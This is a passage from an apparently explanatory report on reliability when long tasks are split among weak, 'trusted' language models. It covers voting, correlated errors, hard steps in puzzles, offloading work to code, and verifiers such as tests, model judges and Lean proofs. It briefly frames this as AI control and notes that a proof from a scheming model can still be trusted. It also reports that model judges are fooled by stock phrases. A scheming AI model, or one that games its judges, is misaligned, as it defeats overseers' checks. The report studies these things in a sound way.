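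Those wrong answers agreed on the move but not on the resulting position. One put disk 13 at the beginning of the list and another put it at the end, so exact matching counted them as separate answers. This split probably helped the correct answer, which had to lead each rival by three votes rather than lead their combined total by three. The correct answer eventually won under both voting rules. Its lead kept growing when the researchers drew more samples after the decision, so the win was not a lucky streak.

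The researchers found no apparent reason why a few steps had much higher error rates than the rest. To measure how much discarding suspicious answers had helped on these steps, they let the model write up to 2,048 tokens in the first two rounds and compared rules for which answers to count.

The error rate jumped from around one in a thousand to about 10% once answers exceeded about 700 tokens. In one long answer, for example, the model overlooked that disk 2 was underneath disk 1 and concluded that three moves were legal. The instructions implied that there was only one, so it went back and forth over the rules until it ran out of tokens. Long answers were so rare, however, that discarding them hardly changed the average error rate and did not change the required margin.

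More importantly, discarding long answers reduced the number of moves where the first two answers were both wrong. If errors had been independent, the whole puzzle would have had at most one or two such moves. The actual number was much higher when the program accepted long answers and repaired their formatting. Some confused answers therefore occur because the particular position makes the same error likely to recur. Discarding long answers removed part of this problem, and the margin of three votes was enough to handle the rest.

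### What the puzzle made easy

Meyerson and colleagues deliberately supplied the strategy because they wanted to measure only *execution* (carrying out a plan), not *insight* (finding one). They add that models most often suggest this same strategy when they aren't given one. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), the laboratory's own account of the work, likewise describes MAKER as a system for "flawless execution of a known plan" and names creative reasoning and planning as the next step. The laboratory has started on this with a small multiplication experiment in which models chose how to split the work.

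The planning was finished before the run began, and an ordinary program assigned the moves and counted the votes. A small model, gpt-4.1-mini, did everything else. This resembles the all-trusted arrangement, although the researchers did not test whether the model could scheme. The result supports the idea that weak models can carry out a very long plan, but it cannot show whether they could produce one for a less familiar task.

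The puzzle is also unusually well suited to voting because each move has one correct answer, short enough for a program to compare exactly. For more open-ended work, Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a language model could judge whether two answers mean the same thing. But a judge that confuses a right answer with a similar wrong one could count votes for the right answer toward the wrong one, and their formulas do not cover such errors.

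The steps were also nearly uniform, so one value of *p* described almost the whole task. In a long project, a worker might do hundreds of routine steps and then face one that it usually gets wrong. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a single such step can make the whole process fail, and they propose extending the theory to steps with different success rates. Those rates would be harder to measure in most real tasks, which do not come with a million known answers, but the researchers expect that a practical estimate will still be possible.

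Meyerson and colleagues say they chose the Towers of Hanoi because they could make the task as long as they wanted, which let them study how a system of language models performs over very many steps. This is their reply to the objection that a short program solves the puzzle perfectly with almost no computation. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) cites a report that the same models that fail to list all the moves can write a program that does. Meyerson and colleagues say that solving the puzzle was never their aim.

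This is a reasonable defence of the puzzle as a test of error correction, but the objection still matters to anyone hoping to replace a strong model. A task whose every step follows a rule this simple doesn't need a strong model, and the experiment doesn't show how much of a strong model's real work consists of such steps.

Some critics make the opposite complaint, that the puzzle is too strict because many real tasks can succeed despite a few mistakes. The reply is that allowing no errors forces researchers to deal with rare failures they would otherwise ignore, and that some safety-critical systems also allow none. If a task allows some errors, voting is easier because a smaller margin is enough.

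### Later tests and extensions

The follow-up experiments on the same puzzle are much smaller. The programmer Robert Allen, who publishes as zircote, rebuilt the method in *maker-rs* (2026) and tested it with gpt-5-mini. The system made all 31 moves of the five-disk puzzle correctly, using an average of 2.7 answers per move. It also solved all 50 arithmetic problems it was given.

Those 31 moves required a prompt with worked examples and an instruction to reason step by step. With a bare prompt, the same model was right on fewer than half of its attempts, and the run failed at the second move. The trial is small and informal, but it shows that *p* depends on the prompt as well as the model. Anyone using weak workers may have to put considerable effort into the instructions before voting can help.

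In a more systematic test, Pushkin and Abbé compared three methods: using a separate call for each step, having a model write the whole solution at once, and restarting the model from the current position whenever it stopped on its own. Separate calls generally worked best, which supports the decision to isolate every step. One exception was GPT-5.2, which did better with restarts on the more complex puzzles.

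Voting suits the Towers of Hanoi well because no single move has a high error rate. In puzzles of up to 12 disks, o4-mini's measured error rate was at most 8% on any move. Even if all 4,095 moves in the 12-disk puzzle had an 8% error rate, the formula would require a margin of only five votes for a 95% chance of success.

Extending the method to office work means giving up exact matching. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the company Lyzr for processing invoices, customer requests and contracts. The system asks small models from different developers for five answers to each subtask. A program turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups answers with similar numbers, so "$5M" and "$5,000,000" count as the same. If the vote is too close, the system collects up to 13 answers.

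Patel and colleagues report that this reduced the error rate per subtask from 5% to 0.11% with five votes, and to 3.4 per million with the additional votes. The last two figures warrant caution because 0.11% is almost exactly what their formula gives for independent errors, and 3.4 per million is the industrial quality standard they named the system after.

The extra votes cannot easily explain the second figure, because the system requests them only when fewer than four of the first five answers agree. With independent errors of 5%, at least four of those five answers would be wrong in about 30 cases per million. If the wrong answers matched, which is the worst case the formula allows, the system would accept them without requesting more votes. Independent errors at that rate would also produce two or more wrong answers among the first five only about 2% of the time, yet about 11% of subtasks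 needed extra votes. Either some subtasks were much harder than others, or the grouping separated answers that meant the same thing. The system is a useful example of how to vote on less uniform work, but its reported error rates are poor evidence that such voting is as reliable as it was in the puzzle.

The theoretical paper *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) treats MAKER as a large-scale example of its principle that splitting a task and cross-checking the parts can keep errors from accumulating, but calls the match "structural rather than mechanism-level". Its mathematics concerns checks that soundly certify a result, whereas a vote provides only statistical evidence, since three workers can agree and still be wrong.

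How often models repeat the same errors depends on the task. When Pushkin and Abbé applied voting with a margin of three to another puzzle, Checkers Jumping, it failed on the longer versions because the models repeatedly made the same errors on a few difficult moves.

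## Shared errors and hard steps: where voting stops working

Voting corrects a piece only if workers give the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. Suppose that 479 of the 480 one-minute pieces have a step success rate of 0.9885, as before, but that a worker gets the remaining piece right only 40% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake. The voting formula then gives these results:

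| Margin *k* | Chance of deciding the hard piece correctly | Chance of getting all 480 pieces right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 31% | 29% |
| 3 | 23% | 23% |
| 5 | 12% | 12% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 1.7% |

A margin of two works best here because it removes most of the errors on the ordinary pieces. A larger margin only makes the mistake on the hard piece more likely to win the vote. With five hard pieces, no margin gives even a 1% chance of finishing the task.

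Voting can still pick the right answer when a model is right less than half the time. If the right answer gets 40% of the votes and the rest divide evenly among three different mistakes, each mistake gets only 20% and the right answer wins. Voting is likely to fail on *hard steps*, where a model is usually wrong and tends to repeat the same error.

### Hard steps in Checkers Jumping

In March 2026, Pushkin and Abbé compared two puzzles to find out how errors are distributed over a long task. They gave o4-mini, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-235B-Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.1-Thinking the winning strategies, so the models only had to carry them out. In one puzzle, the Towers of Hanoi, errors were spread thinly over the moves.

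The other, Checkers Jumping, is played on a single row of cells, with *n* red checkers on the left, *n* blue ones on the right and one empty cell between them. The aim is to swap the two colours. Checkers can only move forward, by sliding into the empty cell or jumping into it over one checker of the other colour. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, so even the version with 17 checkers of each colour needs only 323, compared with a million for the largest Towers of Hanoi run.

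Most of these moves had error rates close to zero, but on a few the models were wrong more than half the time. This happened with o4-mini from 12 checkers per side upward and with GPT-5.2 at 15. The table shows how often each method completed the whole puzzle. Voting used a margin of three. Pushkin and Abbé designed LEAD (Lookahead-Enhanced Atomic Decomposition) to get past hard steps.

| Model | Checkers per side | Moves | Isolated steps | Isolated steps with voting | LEAD |
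|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3-235B | 14 | 224 | 0% | 100% | 84% |
| Qwen3-235B | 15 | 255 | 0% | 94% | 96% |
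| Qwen3-235B | 16 | 288 | 0% | 0% | 60% |

With voting, GPT-5.2 nearly always solved the puzzle with 14 and 16 checkers but never with 15, so its success did not simply fall as the puzzle got longer. A longer task without a hard step can be easier than a shorter task with one, so trials on short versions may give little warning of failures on longer ones.

Each worker had to choose a move and then write out the resulting board. When Pushkin and Abbé tested these two jobs separately with o4-mini, using 32 votes per step, accuracy on the full step was close to accuracy on writing out the board alone. Voting had removed most of the errors in choosing moves. The remaining errors came from copying long rows of identical symbols. o4-mini tended to leave out a red checker, while GPT-5.2 tended to add a blue one. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering the checkers might help, though they did not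 test this. An ordinary program could update the board without errors. Some steps may therefore be hard because of how a piece of the task is presented, and rewriting that piece could be easier than finding a better model.

### Looking ahead from more than one starting point

LEAD begins each step by collecting single-move answers, normally as many as there are checkers per side. If they all agree, it accepts the move. If they don't, it has the model write out the next eight moves from the current position and, separately, eight moves from the position one step earlier. An attempt from the earlier position counts only if it reproduces the move LEAD has already accepted. LEAD takes the move for the disputed step from each attempt as a vote and collects attempts until one move leads by three votes.

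A model that writes out several moves may detect that a mistake leads to trouble later. Starting from an earlier position also changes the problem the model is given. On the hardest step of the 15-checker puzzle, GPT-5.2 was right 50% of the time when it started at that step, 74% when it started one step earlier, and 100% when it started two or three steps earlier.

Combining overlapping attempts from different positions mattered most. With 13 checkers, o4-mini completed the puzzle in 76% of runs with the full method, 28% without the look-ahead, and none without the overlapping attempts.

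These results are a reason not to always use the smallest possible pieces. The calculation that favoured one step per worker assumed that a worker's success rate on a step does not depend on where the worker starts. On a hard step, it can depend on that, and a worker that sees only that step has no earlier or later moves to help correct it. But larger pieces also have drawbacks. o4-mini's average accuracy on easy moves fell slightly when it looked ahead, so LEAD looks ahead only after a disagreement. For the 13-checker puzzle, o4-mini used about 7 million tokens per solution with LEAD, compared with 1.5 million for voting and 0.46 million for isolated steps.

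LEAD also fails if all the initial answers agree on an error. If a model makes the same mistake 90% of the time, 17 answers will all be wrong about one time in six. Unanimous errors were frequent enough for GPT-5.2 with 17 checkers and Qwen3-235B with 16 that the usual settings would have left the success rate near zero. Pushkin and Abbé raised the number of initial answers to 70, which made these errors much rarer but increased GPT-5.2's token use to 43.5 million, or roughly 135,000 per move.

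### Hard steps are common on difficult questions

Checkers Jumping has only a few hard steps, but small models face many more when the questions are difficult. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) collected at least 64 answers per question from each of two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 198 graduate-level science questions. Taking a vote instead of a single answer lowered the chance of being right on 57% of the questions for one model and 66% for the other. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34% to 37% and from 27% to 31%, because voting helped a great deal on a minority of questions. Those gains don't make up for the losses when a task is split into pieces that all have to be right.

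Agreement was a poor guide to correctness in this test. Even among the questions with the highest agreement, the most common answer was right only 53% of the time for one model and 29% for the other. A system like LEAD, which looks more closely only when workers disagree, would miss many of these errors.

Letting a model reason before it answers reduces the number of hard steps. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, keeping everything else about each model the same. Across five sets of questions, the share of questions that a model got right in fewer than half of its attempts fell from 37% to 14% with reasoning on. But the models' wrong answers also matched more often with reasoning on, in all ten comparisons, so errors on the remaining hard steps are more difficult to outvote. Developers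 who restrict trusted models to short reasoning have to accept more hard steps.

### What correlated votes are worth

Pushkin and Abbé found that the four models struggled with largely different moves in the 13-checker puzzle. They suggest combining models for this reason but did not try it. In principle, it could work very well. Suppose two other models each get the hard piece right 95% of the time. If each vote comes from one of the three models, chosen at random, the average success rate on that piece is 77%, and voting until one answer leads by three gives the right answer 97% of the time. In this simple case, mixing works as long as the pool's average success rate is above one half on every piece.

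How often that is true depends on whether the models make the same errors. Let *r* be the correlation between the errors of any two voters, which is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. If a single vote has variance σ², the average of *n* votes has variance

σ²·(1 + (n − 1)·r) / n

The average of *m* independent votes would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of independent votes*:

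m = n / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

As *n* grows, *m* approaches 1/r. Aksu (2026) points out in *Odds Law* that at a correlation of 0.1, a committee of a thousand is worth about ten independent voters. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence follows from another. At that correlation, the nine votes were worth 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar models could not have raised that above about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member.

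The effective number describes how much the vote share fluctuates, but Aksu also derives a limit on how often the majority is wrong. Suppose the voters share some cause of error, such as a confusing question or a gap in their training data, and their errors are otherwise independent. With very many votes, the majority is wrong exactly when the shared cause pushes the voters' success rate below one half. More votes of the same kind cannot reduce the error rate further. If shared causes never push the success rate that low, correlation only means that more votes are needed.

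The average correlation can therefore be a misleading guide to whether voting will work. In the example with one hard piece among 480, repeated answers from the same model have an average error correlation of only about 0.06, yet voting cannot reliably complete the task. If half the pieces had *p* = 0.99 and the other half *p* = 0.6, the correlation would be higher, about 0.23, but enough votes would get every piece right.

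### How often models make the same errors

Repeated answers from one model are the easiest votes to collect, but on some tasks they add almost nothing. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 models that checked facts, mathematical solutions, programs and answers to trick questions. The median correlation between repeated votes from the same model was 1.00, and taking the majority of three such votes barely reduced the losses from wrong decisions. Open-weight models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6. These are *latent* correlations, which compare hidden scores assumed to lie behind the yes-or-no votes, and they are usually higher than ordinary error correlations.

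Under their model, if a single voter is right with probability *p* and the latent correlation is ρ, the error rate of an unlimited committee is

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *p* = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, the error rate falls from 20% for one voter to about 14% for an unlimited number. If the same correlation applied to the 480 pieces, unlimited voting would complete the task only about 45% of the time, whereas independent votes need a margin of just three to reach 99.9%. This is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the correlation on such pieces. In the Towers of Hanoi, repeated answers from one small model came much closer to independence, presumably because its errors were mostly slips and not mistaken beliefs.

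Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on one large set of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong in the first set, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In the second set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

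This last result is mildly encouraging for trusted models, since weaker models seem to make more varied errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found the same pattern when models judged which of two answers was better. The average error correlation was 0.20 among five small open-weight models and 0.56 among three frontier models from different companies. But the small models averaged 66% accuracy individually and reached 70.5% by majority vote, while the frontier models averaged 92%.

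Accuracy often matters more than diversity. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If their error rates on false claims are *a* and *b*, and their errors have correlation *r*, the rate is

a·b + r·√(a(1 − a)·b(1 − b))

If two models each err 20% of the time, reducing the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the rate of shared errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. If the correlation stays at 0.36, reducing both error rates to 15% lowers the rate of shared errors to 6.8%. Gorbett and colleagues read models' judgements from their internal activations. In one set of tests, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation by about 0.1, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activations, shared errors rose slightly.

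### What happens when different models vote

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions written and reviewed by lawyers and law students. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

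Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help, which is true for someone who can use the best model. But the 15 models averaged about 75% accuracy, and the majority did better than 11 of them. An all-trusted system cannot use the best model, so the relevant comparison is between a group of trusted models and the best trusted one. Some of the shared failures also had little to do with legal reasoning, because a few of the hardest questions referred to documents that the models had not received or to a court ruling that was probably too recent for their training data.

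Majorities lose to the best model partly because models differ in ability. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) formed all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models. On the harder of two sets of questions, the majority was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the group's best member, because weaker models outvoted stronger ones. But among six models of similar accuracy, mixing three models was on average 2.7 points more accurate than asking the best one three times. Trusted models may be well placed to benefit from mixing, since the same tests exclude any model above a certain ability.

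Voting helps little when models make the same errors, even if the models are similarly able. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), three models that were each right about 82% of the time gained only one percentage point from voting. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69. If the errors had been independent, voting would have added about nine points.

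Chen also measured how often every model in a large pool fails on the same question. When that happens, no vote or other method of choosing among their answers can succeed. All 67 models failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, although a standard calculation from their pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. In a separate programming test, all 18 models failed on 5 of 63 problems.

Chen tested models on 79 graduate-level science questions and found none that every model got wrong when the questions were multiple-choice, but ten that every model got wrong when they had to write their own answers. In a large pool, at least one model will usually guess the right option, so multiple-choice tests probably understate how often models fail together on real work, which seldom comes with a list of options.

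### Why different hard steps do not always rescue the vote

These results seem to conflict with the finding that models have largely different hard steps in Checkers Jumping. Part of the explanation is that the two findings involve different kinds of error. Models may miscopy a row of symbols in different places because they process text differently, but those that learned from much the same writing are likely to share its misconceptions and gaps. Mixing models should therefore help more with slips in following a known procedure than with questions of knowledge or judgement.

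The two findings also concern different questions. Even when models fail on different items, the vote can still be wrong, because the right answer has to be the most common one. In the Colombian test, the majority was wrong on about 48 questions, but all 15 models were wrong on only five. On the other 43 or so, at least one model had the right answer and was outvoted.

Some of these answers can be recovered. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) find where several attempts diverge and have another model compare the reasoning on each side, without treating the number of supporters as evidence. Using models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, they gained about three percentage points over majority voting on average. On school mathematics problems where the majority was wrong but a minority was right, their method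 picked the right answer 65% of the time. The method still depends on a model's judgement and needs at least one attempt to be correct.

Even rare shared errors are a serious problem in a long task. A pool of models that agrees on a wrong answer in about one piece in 700 has only an even chance of getting all 480 pieces right. The error rates in these tests are far higher, but the questions were much harder than most one-minute pieces would be. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring shared mistakes on a small set of examples with trusted answers before choosing a voting method. A small set can reveal common misconceptions, but it would probably miss an error that affects one piece in several hundred.

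## Replacing model judgement with programs and checks

Voting cannot correct a mistake that every worker makes, because all the votes come from models. Developers can rely less on the workers' knowledge by giving part of the task to ordinary code, or by having workers produce many candidates and a verifier choose among them.

### Giving part of the task to code

When code takes over a piece of the task, such as copying the board in Checkers Jumping, no model can get that piece wrong. If code does 400 of the 480 one-minute pieces without error, the chance of finishing the eight-hour task rises from 0.4% to 40%, even without voting on the other 80.

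In *Decompose, Don't Expand*, Gowda (2026) measured the effect in a program for editing 3D scenes. A user types a request in plain language, and the system works out which parts of the scene to change, which operation to apply and with what values. Gowda ran nine models on 88 test items, from a model with 0.5 billion parameters to frontier models such as Claude Fable 5.1. At first, each model had to compose the whole edit. Then code chose the parts and the operation wherever the request was unambiguous, and the models did the rest.

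| Subtask | 0.5B model, before | 0.5B model, after | Claude Fable 5.1, before | Claude Fable 5.1, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the parts | 5% | 91% | 68% | 91% |
| Choosing the operation | 9% | 86% | 100% | 86% |
| Extracting the values | 68% | 86% | 95% | 91% |
| Several operations in one request | 0% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Naming an unlabelled part | 67% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| Overall | 27% | 85% | 89% | 90% |

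Across all nine models, overall scores ranged from 27% to 89% before code supplied the selection and from 85% to 90% afterwards. The smallest model had mostly failed by writing text that contained no usable operation, which happened in 51 of 88 cases. After the change, this never happened, and the model's average answer shrank from 1,385 tokens to 26.

The code also made mistakes, choosing the right operation only 86% of the time, while six of the nine models had managed 95% or more by themselves. Switching to code helped weak models a great deal but made results worse for strong ones on that subtask. Code also repeats its mistakes exactly, so voting cannot remove them, but a programmer who finds one can fix it permanently.

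The models still had to name unlabelled parts, and stronger models did this better. The code could find parts only if someone had already named them. People made those labels by hand, and Gowda counts this as part of the work the method requires. The evidence is also thin, since it comes from a single domain with 9 to 22 items per subtask, and most of the frontier results are from one run.

Gowda proposes three conditions for moving work into code in this way. Every object needs a stable name, a program must be able to list all the objects, and each operation must either apply cleanly or fail cleanly. File systems and databases meet these conditions, but a photograph does not.

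### Many attempts and one verifier

For work that code cannot do, it may still be able to check the result. If a worker succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt and the attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one success in *n* attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With a perfect verifier, the success rate equals the chance that at least one attempt is right, because the verifier rejects every wrong attempt and accepts the first right one. Repeated attempts can therefore solve hard steps on which voting fails. If each attempt has a *p* = 0.4 chance of being right, ten attempts succeed 99.4% of the time. At *p* = 0.05, 90 attempts are enough for 99%.

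A model's average success rate can give too high an estimate of how many problems it will solve in repeated attempts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct has an average success rate of 27% per attempt on a set of 128 mathematics problems. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a right answer for 96% of them. The real figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

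Most verifiers also make mistakes. Let τ be the chance that a verifier accepts a right answer and *f* the chance that it accepts a wrong one, known as its false-positive rate. An attempt is then right and accepted with probability *a* = τ·p, and accepted at all with probability *s* = τ·p + f·(1 − p). Iyengar's formula for the chance of ending with a right answer is

success rate = (a/s)·(1 − (1 − s)^n)

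The first factor is the share of accepted answers that are right. The second is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one of the *n* attempts, which approaches 1 as *n* grows. More attempts don't change the first factor, so it is a ceiling on the success rate. The table gives this ceiling for a verifier that accepts every right answer.

| Step success rate *p* | *f* = 1% | *f* = 10% | *f* = 30% |
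|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9885 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| 0.4 | 98.5% | 87% | 69% |
| 0.05 | 84% | 34% | 15% |

A mediocre verifier is therefore most useful where the worker is already good. With *p* = 0.9885, a test that catches 90% of wrong pieces raises the chance of getting all 480 pieces right from 0.4% to 57%, and one that catches 99% raises it to 95%. Voting with a margin of two gives about the same result as the better test, but takes about 980 worker calls instead of 486. Unlike a repair process that spoils 1% of the correct pieces, a test that wrongly rejects 1% of them does little harm, because the worker tries again.

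### Why a weak model may never catch up

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found such ceilings in two sets of short programming problems. They used the problems' original tests as the verifier, then checked the accepted programs with much more extensive tests. Weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often. GPT-4o was the strongest model in the comparison, and for some models an accepted program was less likely to be right than GPT-4o's first attempt, so those models could not have matched it however many attempts they made.

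Further attempts can even be harmful. Easy problems usually yield an accepted program early, so later attempts go mostly to hard problems, where an accepted program is more likely to be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues assumed that a wrong program does four times as much damage as a right one does good. For all four models they examined under this assumption, the best policy was to stop after at most five attempts, even if computing cost nothing. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in mathematics, where accepted answers were more often wrong if the model had needed many attempts. People building a system from weak models should therefore be suspicious of a piece that passes only on the fiftieth attempt.

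Iyengar's later analysis qualifies the earlier finding in favour of weak models. On one of the two problem sets, the original tests accepted 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs but only 1.5% of those from Vicuna-7B, a much weaker model. A strong model's wrong programs are presumably closer to being right. The two results are compatible because a weak model writes far more wrong programs. If it is right 10% of the time and the tests accept 1.5% of its errors, about 12% of its accepted programs are wrong. For a strong model that is right 90% of the time, with tests that accept 31% of its errors, the figure is about 3%. The ceiling depends on both the worker and the tests, so developers have to remeasure it whenever they change either.

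Newer small models given many attempts can outperform a strong model's single attempt if something reliable grades their work. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) tested models on 100 command-line tasks, such as configuring systems and repairing code. Tmax-9B, with 9 billion parameters, solved 84% of the tasks at least once in 32 attempts. GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open-weight models, solved 73% in a single attempt. On a harder set of tasks, both figures were about 62%.

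Those figures rely on each task's grader to identify the successes. Suvarna and colleagues also had models choose among 32 attempts by another small model, Qwen3.5-9B. A random choice was right 42% of the time, and a perfect one would have been right 85% of the time. Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly 54% of the time, Tmax-9B 55% and GLM-5.2 65%. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B had succeeded in only one of 32 attempts but judged 31 of them successful. So without an outside check, the small model's extra attempts did not raise its success rate to that of the large model's first attempt.

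### Running the code or asking a model

Hu (2026), in *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*, compared ways of choosing among the same candidate programs. Qwen3.6-35B wrote five programs for each of about a thousand programming problems, and Hu repeated this three times. The table shows how often each method chose a correct program, and how often it replaced a correct first program with a wrong one.

| How the program was chosen | Right | Right first program lost |
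|---|---|---|
| Always the first | 72.3% | 0% |
| By a smaller model from another family | 74.3% | 5.6% |
| By running tests that a model wrote | 75.0% | 0.1% |
| By a model from the same family | 75.8% | 4.7% |
| By running the tests supplied with the problem | 80.5% | 0% |
| Perfect choice | 84.1% | 0% |

Running the supplied tests captured more than two thirds of the possible gain and did no harm. The model judges turned many failures into successes, but also some successes into failures. On a set of graduate-level science questions, where no program could check the answers, the judges did more harm than good. The same-family judge changed 5 answers from wrong to right and 15 from right to wrong.

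Running code is a reliable check only if the tests are good. The supplied tests agreed with the official verdict on 93% of the individual programs, but the model-written tests agreed on only 53%. In nearly two thirds of cases, there were no model-written tests or no program passed them, so the system fell back on the first program. This fallback explains why the model-written tests did so little harm. Hu describes the supplied tests as a partial oracle, since they come with the problem and may overlap with the official ones, whereas in ordinary work someone has to write tests that good.

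### Ranking the verifiers

Proof checkers are the strongest verifiers. The best known is Lean, a formal language in which people or models write mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every deduction, so a wrong proof should never pass. With no false positives, there is no ceiling on what repeated attempts can achieve. Formal proof is also one of the few kinds of work whose author need not be trusted, because a proof the kernel accepts is just as sound if a scheming model wrote it.

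However, the checker guarantees only that the formal statement is true. In September 2026, OpenAI proved that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids under an external force, can break down in finite time. The proof came with about 230,000 lines of Lean. In *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, Liu (2026) recounts a dispute over whether the formal statement captured the informal one. Similarly, a program can be proved to meet a specification that leaves out something its users need.

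Tests have the same weakness, and they also cover only some of the possible inputs. Among the wrong programs that Stroebl and colleagues examined by hand, one failed on an empty list and another was too slow for large inputs.

Model judges are weaker still and mostly err by accepting wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, cites a model judge with 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives on a set of mathematics problems. If a judge with those error rates checked the 480 pieces, the chance of getting them all right would rise only to about 11%. The review also cites experiments in which an "answer" made of a single symbol or a stock opening phrase fooled Llama-3-70B about 81% of the time. Some judges err in the other direction. One specialised model accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39% of right ones, which would be acceptable when new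 attempts take little compute.

Adding more judges helps only if most of them reject the typical wrong answer. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight model judges on two sets of questions. On the mathematics set, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six judges, and replacing a single verdict with the majority of nine raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 51% to 53%. On the science set, majority voting lowered that share by a quarter and improved the final success rate by one to five percentage points. Extra verdicts raise the ceiling on the success rate exactly when they increase the acceptance rate of right answers by a larger factor than that of wrong ones.

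People decide what counts as a right answer, and studies of model judges often use human experts as the standard. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, model judges marked fewer of the accepted answers wrong than human experts did. But people are too slow and expensive to check thousands of pieces, and they can check only work they can follow.

### Small provers and the lemmas they can manage

Formal proof suits decomposition because the checker can verify each piece and also verify that the pieces fit together. A planner splits a theorem by writing a sketch, which is a list of intermediate statements, or *lemmas*, with placeholders for their proofs. Lean can confirm that the lemmas together imply the theorem before anyone has proved them. Workers then prove the lemmas separately, and the theorem is proved once every lemma is.

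In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (April 2025), Ren, Shao and colleagues had the large model DeepSeek-V3 write such sketches and a 7-billion-parameter prover fill them in, using earlier lemmas as premises for later ones. To get training data for new provers, they collected proofs of hundreds of problems that the small prover could not solve whole but could solve lemma by lemma. Their best-known results, including solving 49 of 658 problems from the Putnam undergraduate competition, come from a 671-billion-parameter model, so they are little evidence of what small models can do.

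Later that year, *Hilbert* (Varambally, Voice and colleagues, 2025) used the same division of labour to solve problems directly. On 244 problems, many of them from school competitions, a 7-billion-parameter prover succeeded 61% of the time with four attempts and 75% with 8,192. When Gemini 2.5 Pro split the theorems into lemmas for it, the system solved 98%. Gemini alone had solved only 49% in Lean with 16,384 attempts. But Gemini also judged whether unproved lemmas were true, wrote short proofs of some that the small prover had failed to prove, and split others again, so the result does not show how much the small prover could have done with the lemmas alone.

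Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Goedel-Code-Prover*, used a model with 8 billion parameters to prove that short programs meet their specifications. The model both splits each problem and proves the parts, without help from a large model. It succeeded on 62% of 427 problems, compared with 24% for the best rival, a prover with 32 billion parameters.

Automatic checks that took little compute made up for the planner's weakness. Lean rejected between 45% and 59% of the proposed splits, depending on the problem set, because the lemmas did not imply the theorem. Another program tested each lemma on random inputs and discarded the split if it found a counterexample. The system then ranked the surviving splits by how much simpler the lemmas were than the original goal, measured by counting operators. In one example, the goal was to prove that a program finds the only number that appears once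 in a list. That goal has 18 operators, and a good split gives two lemmas with 7 and 8.

These figures overstate what small models achieve without help. The system searched repeatedly and received error messages from Lean, while most of its rivals wrote whole proofs independently, so the comparison did not hold computing power equal. The small model had also been trained on more than 400,000 examples produced by the frontier models GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash. The system ran without those strong models, but its training drew on much of their skill at splitting problems and writing proofs.

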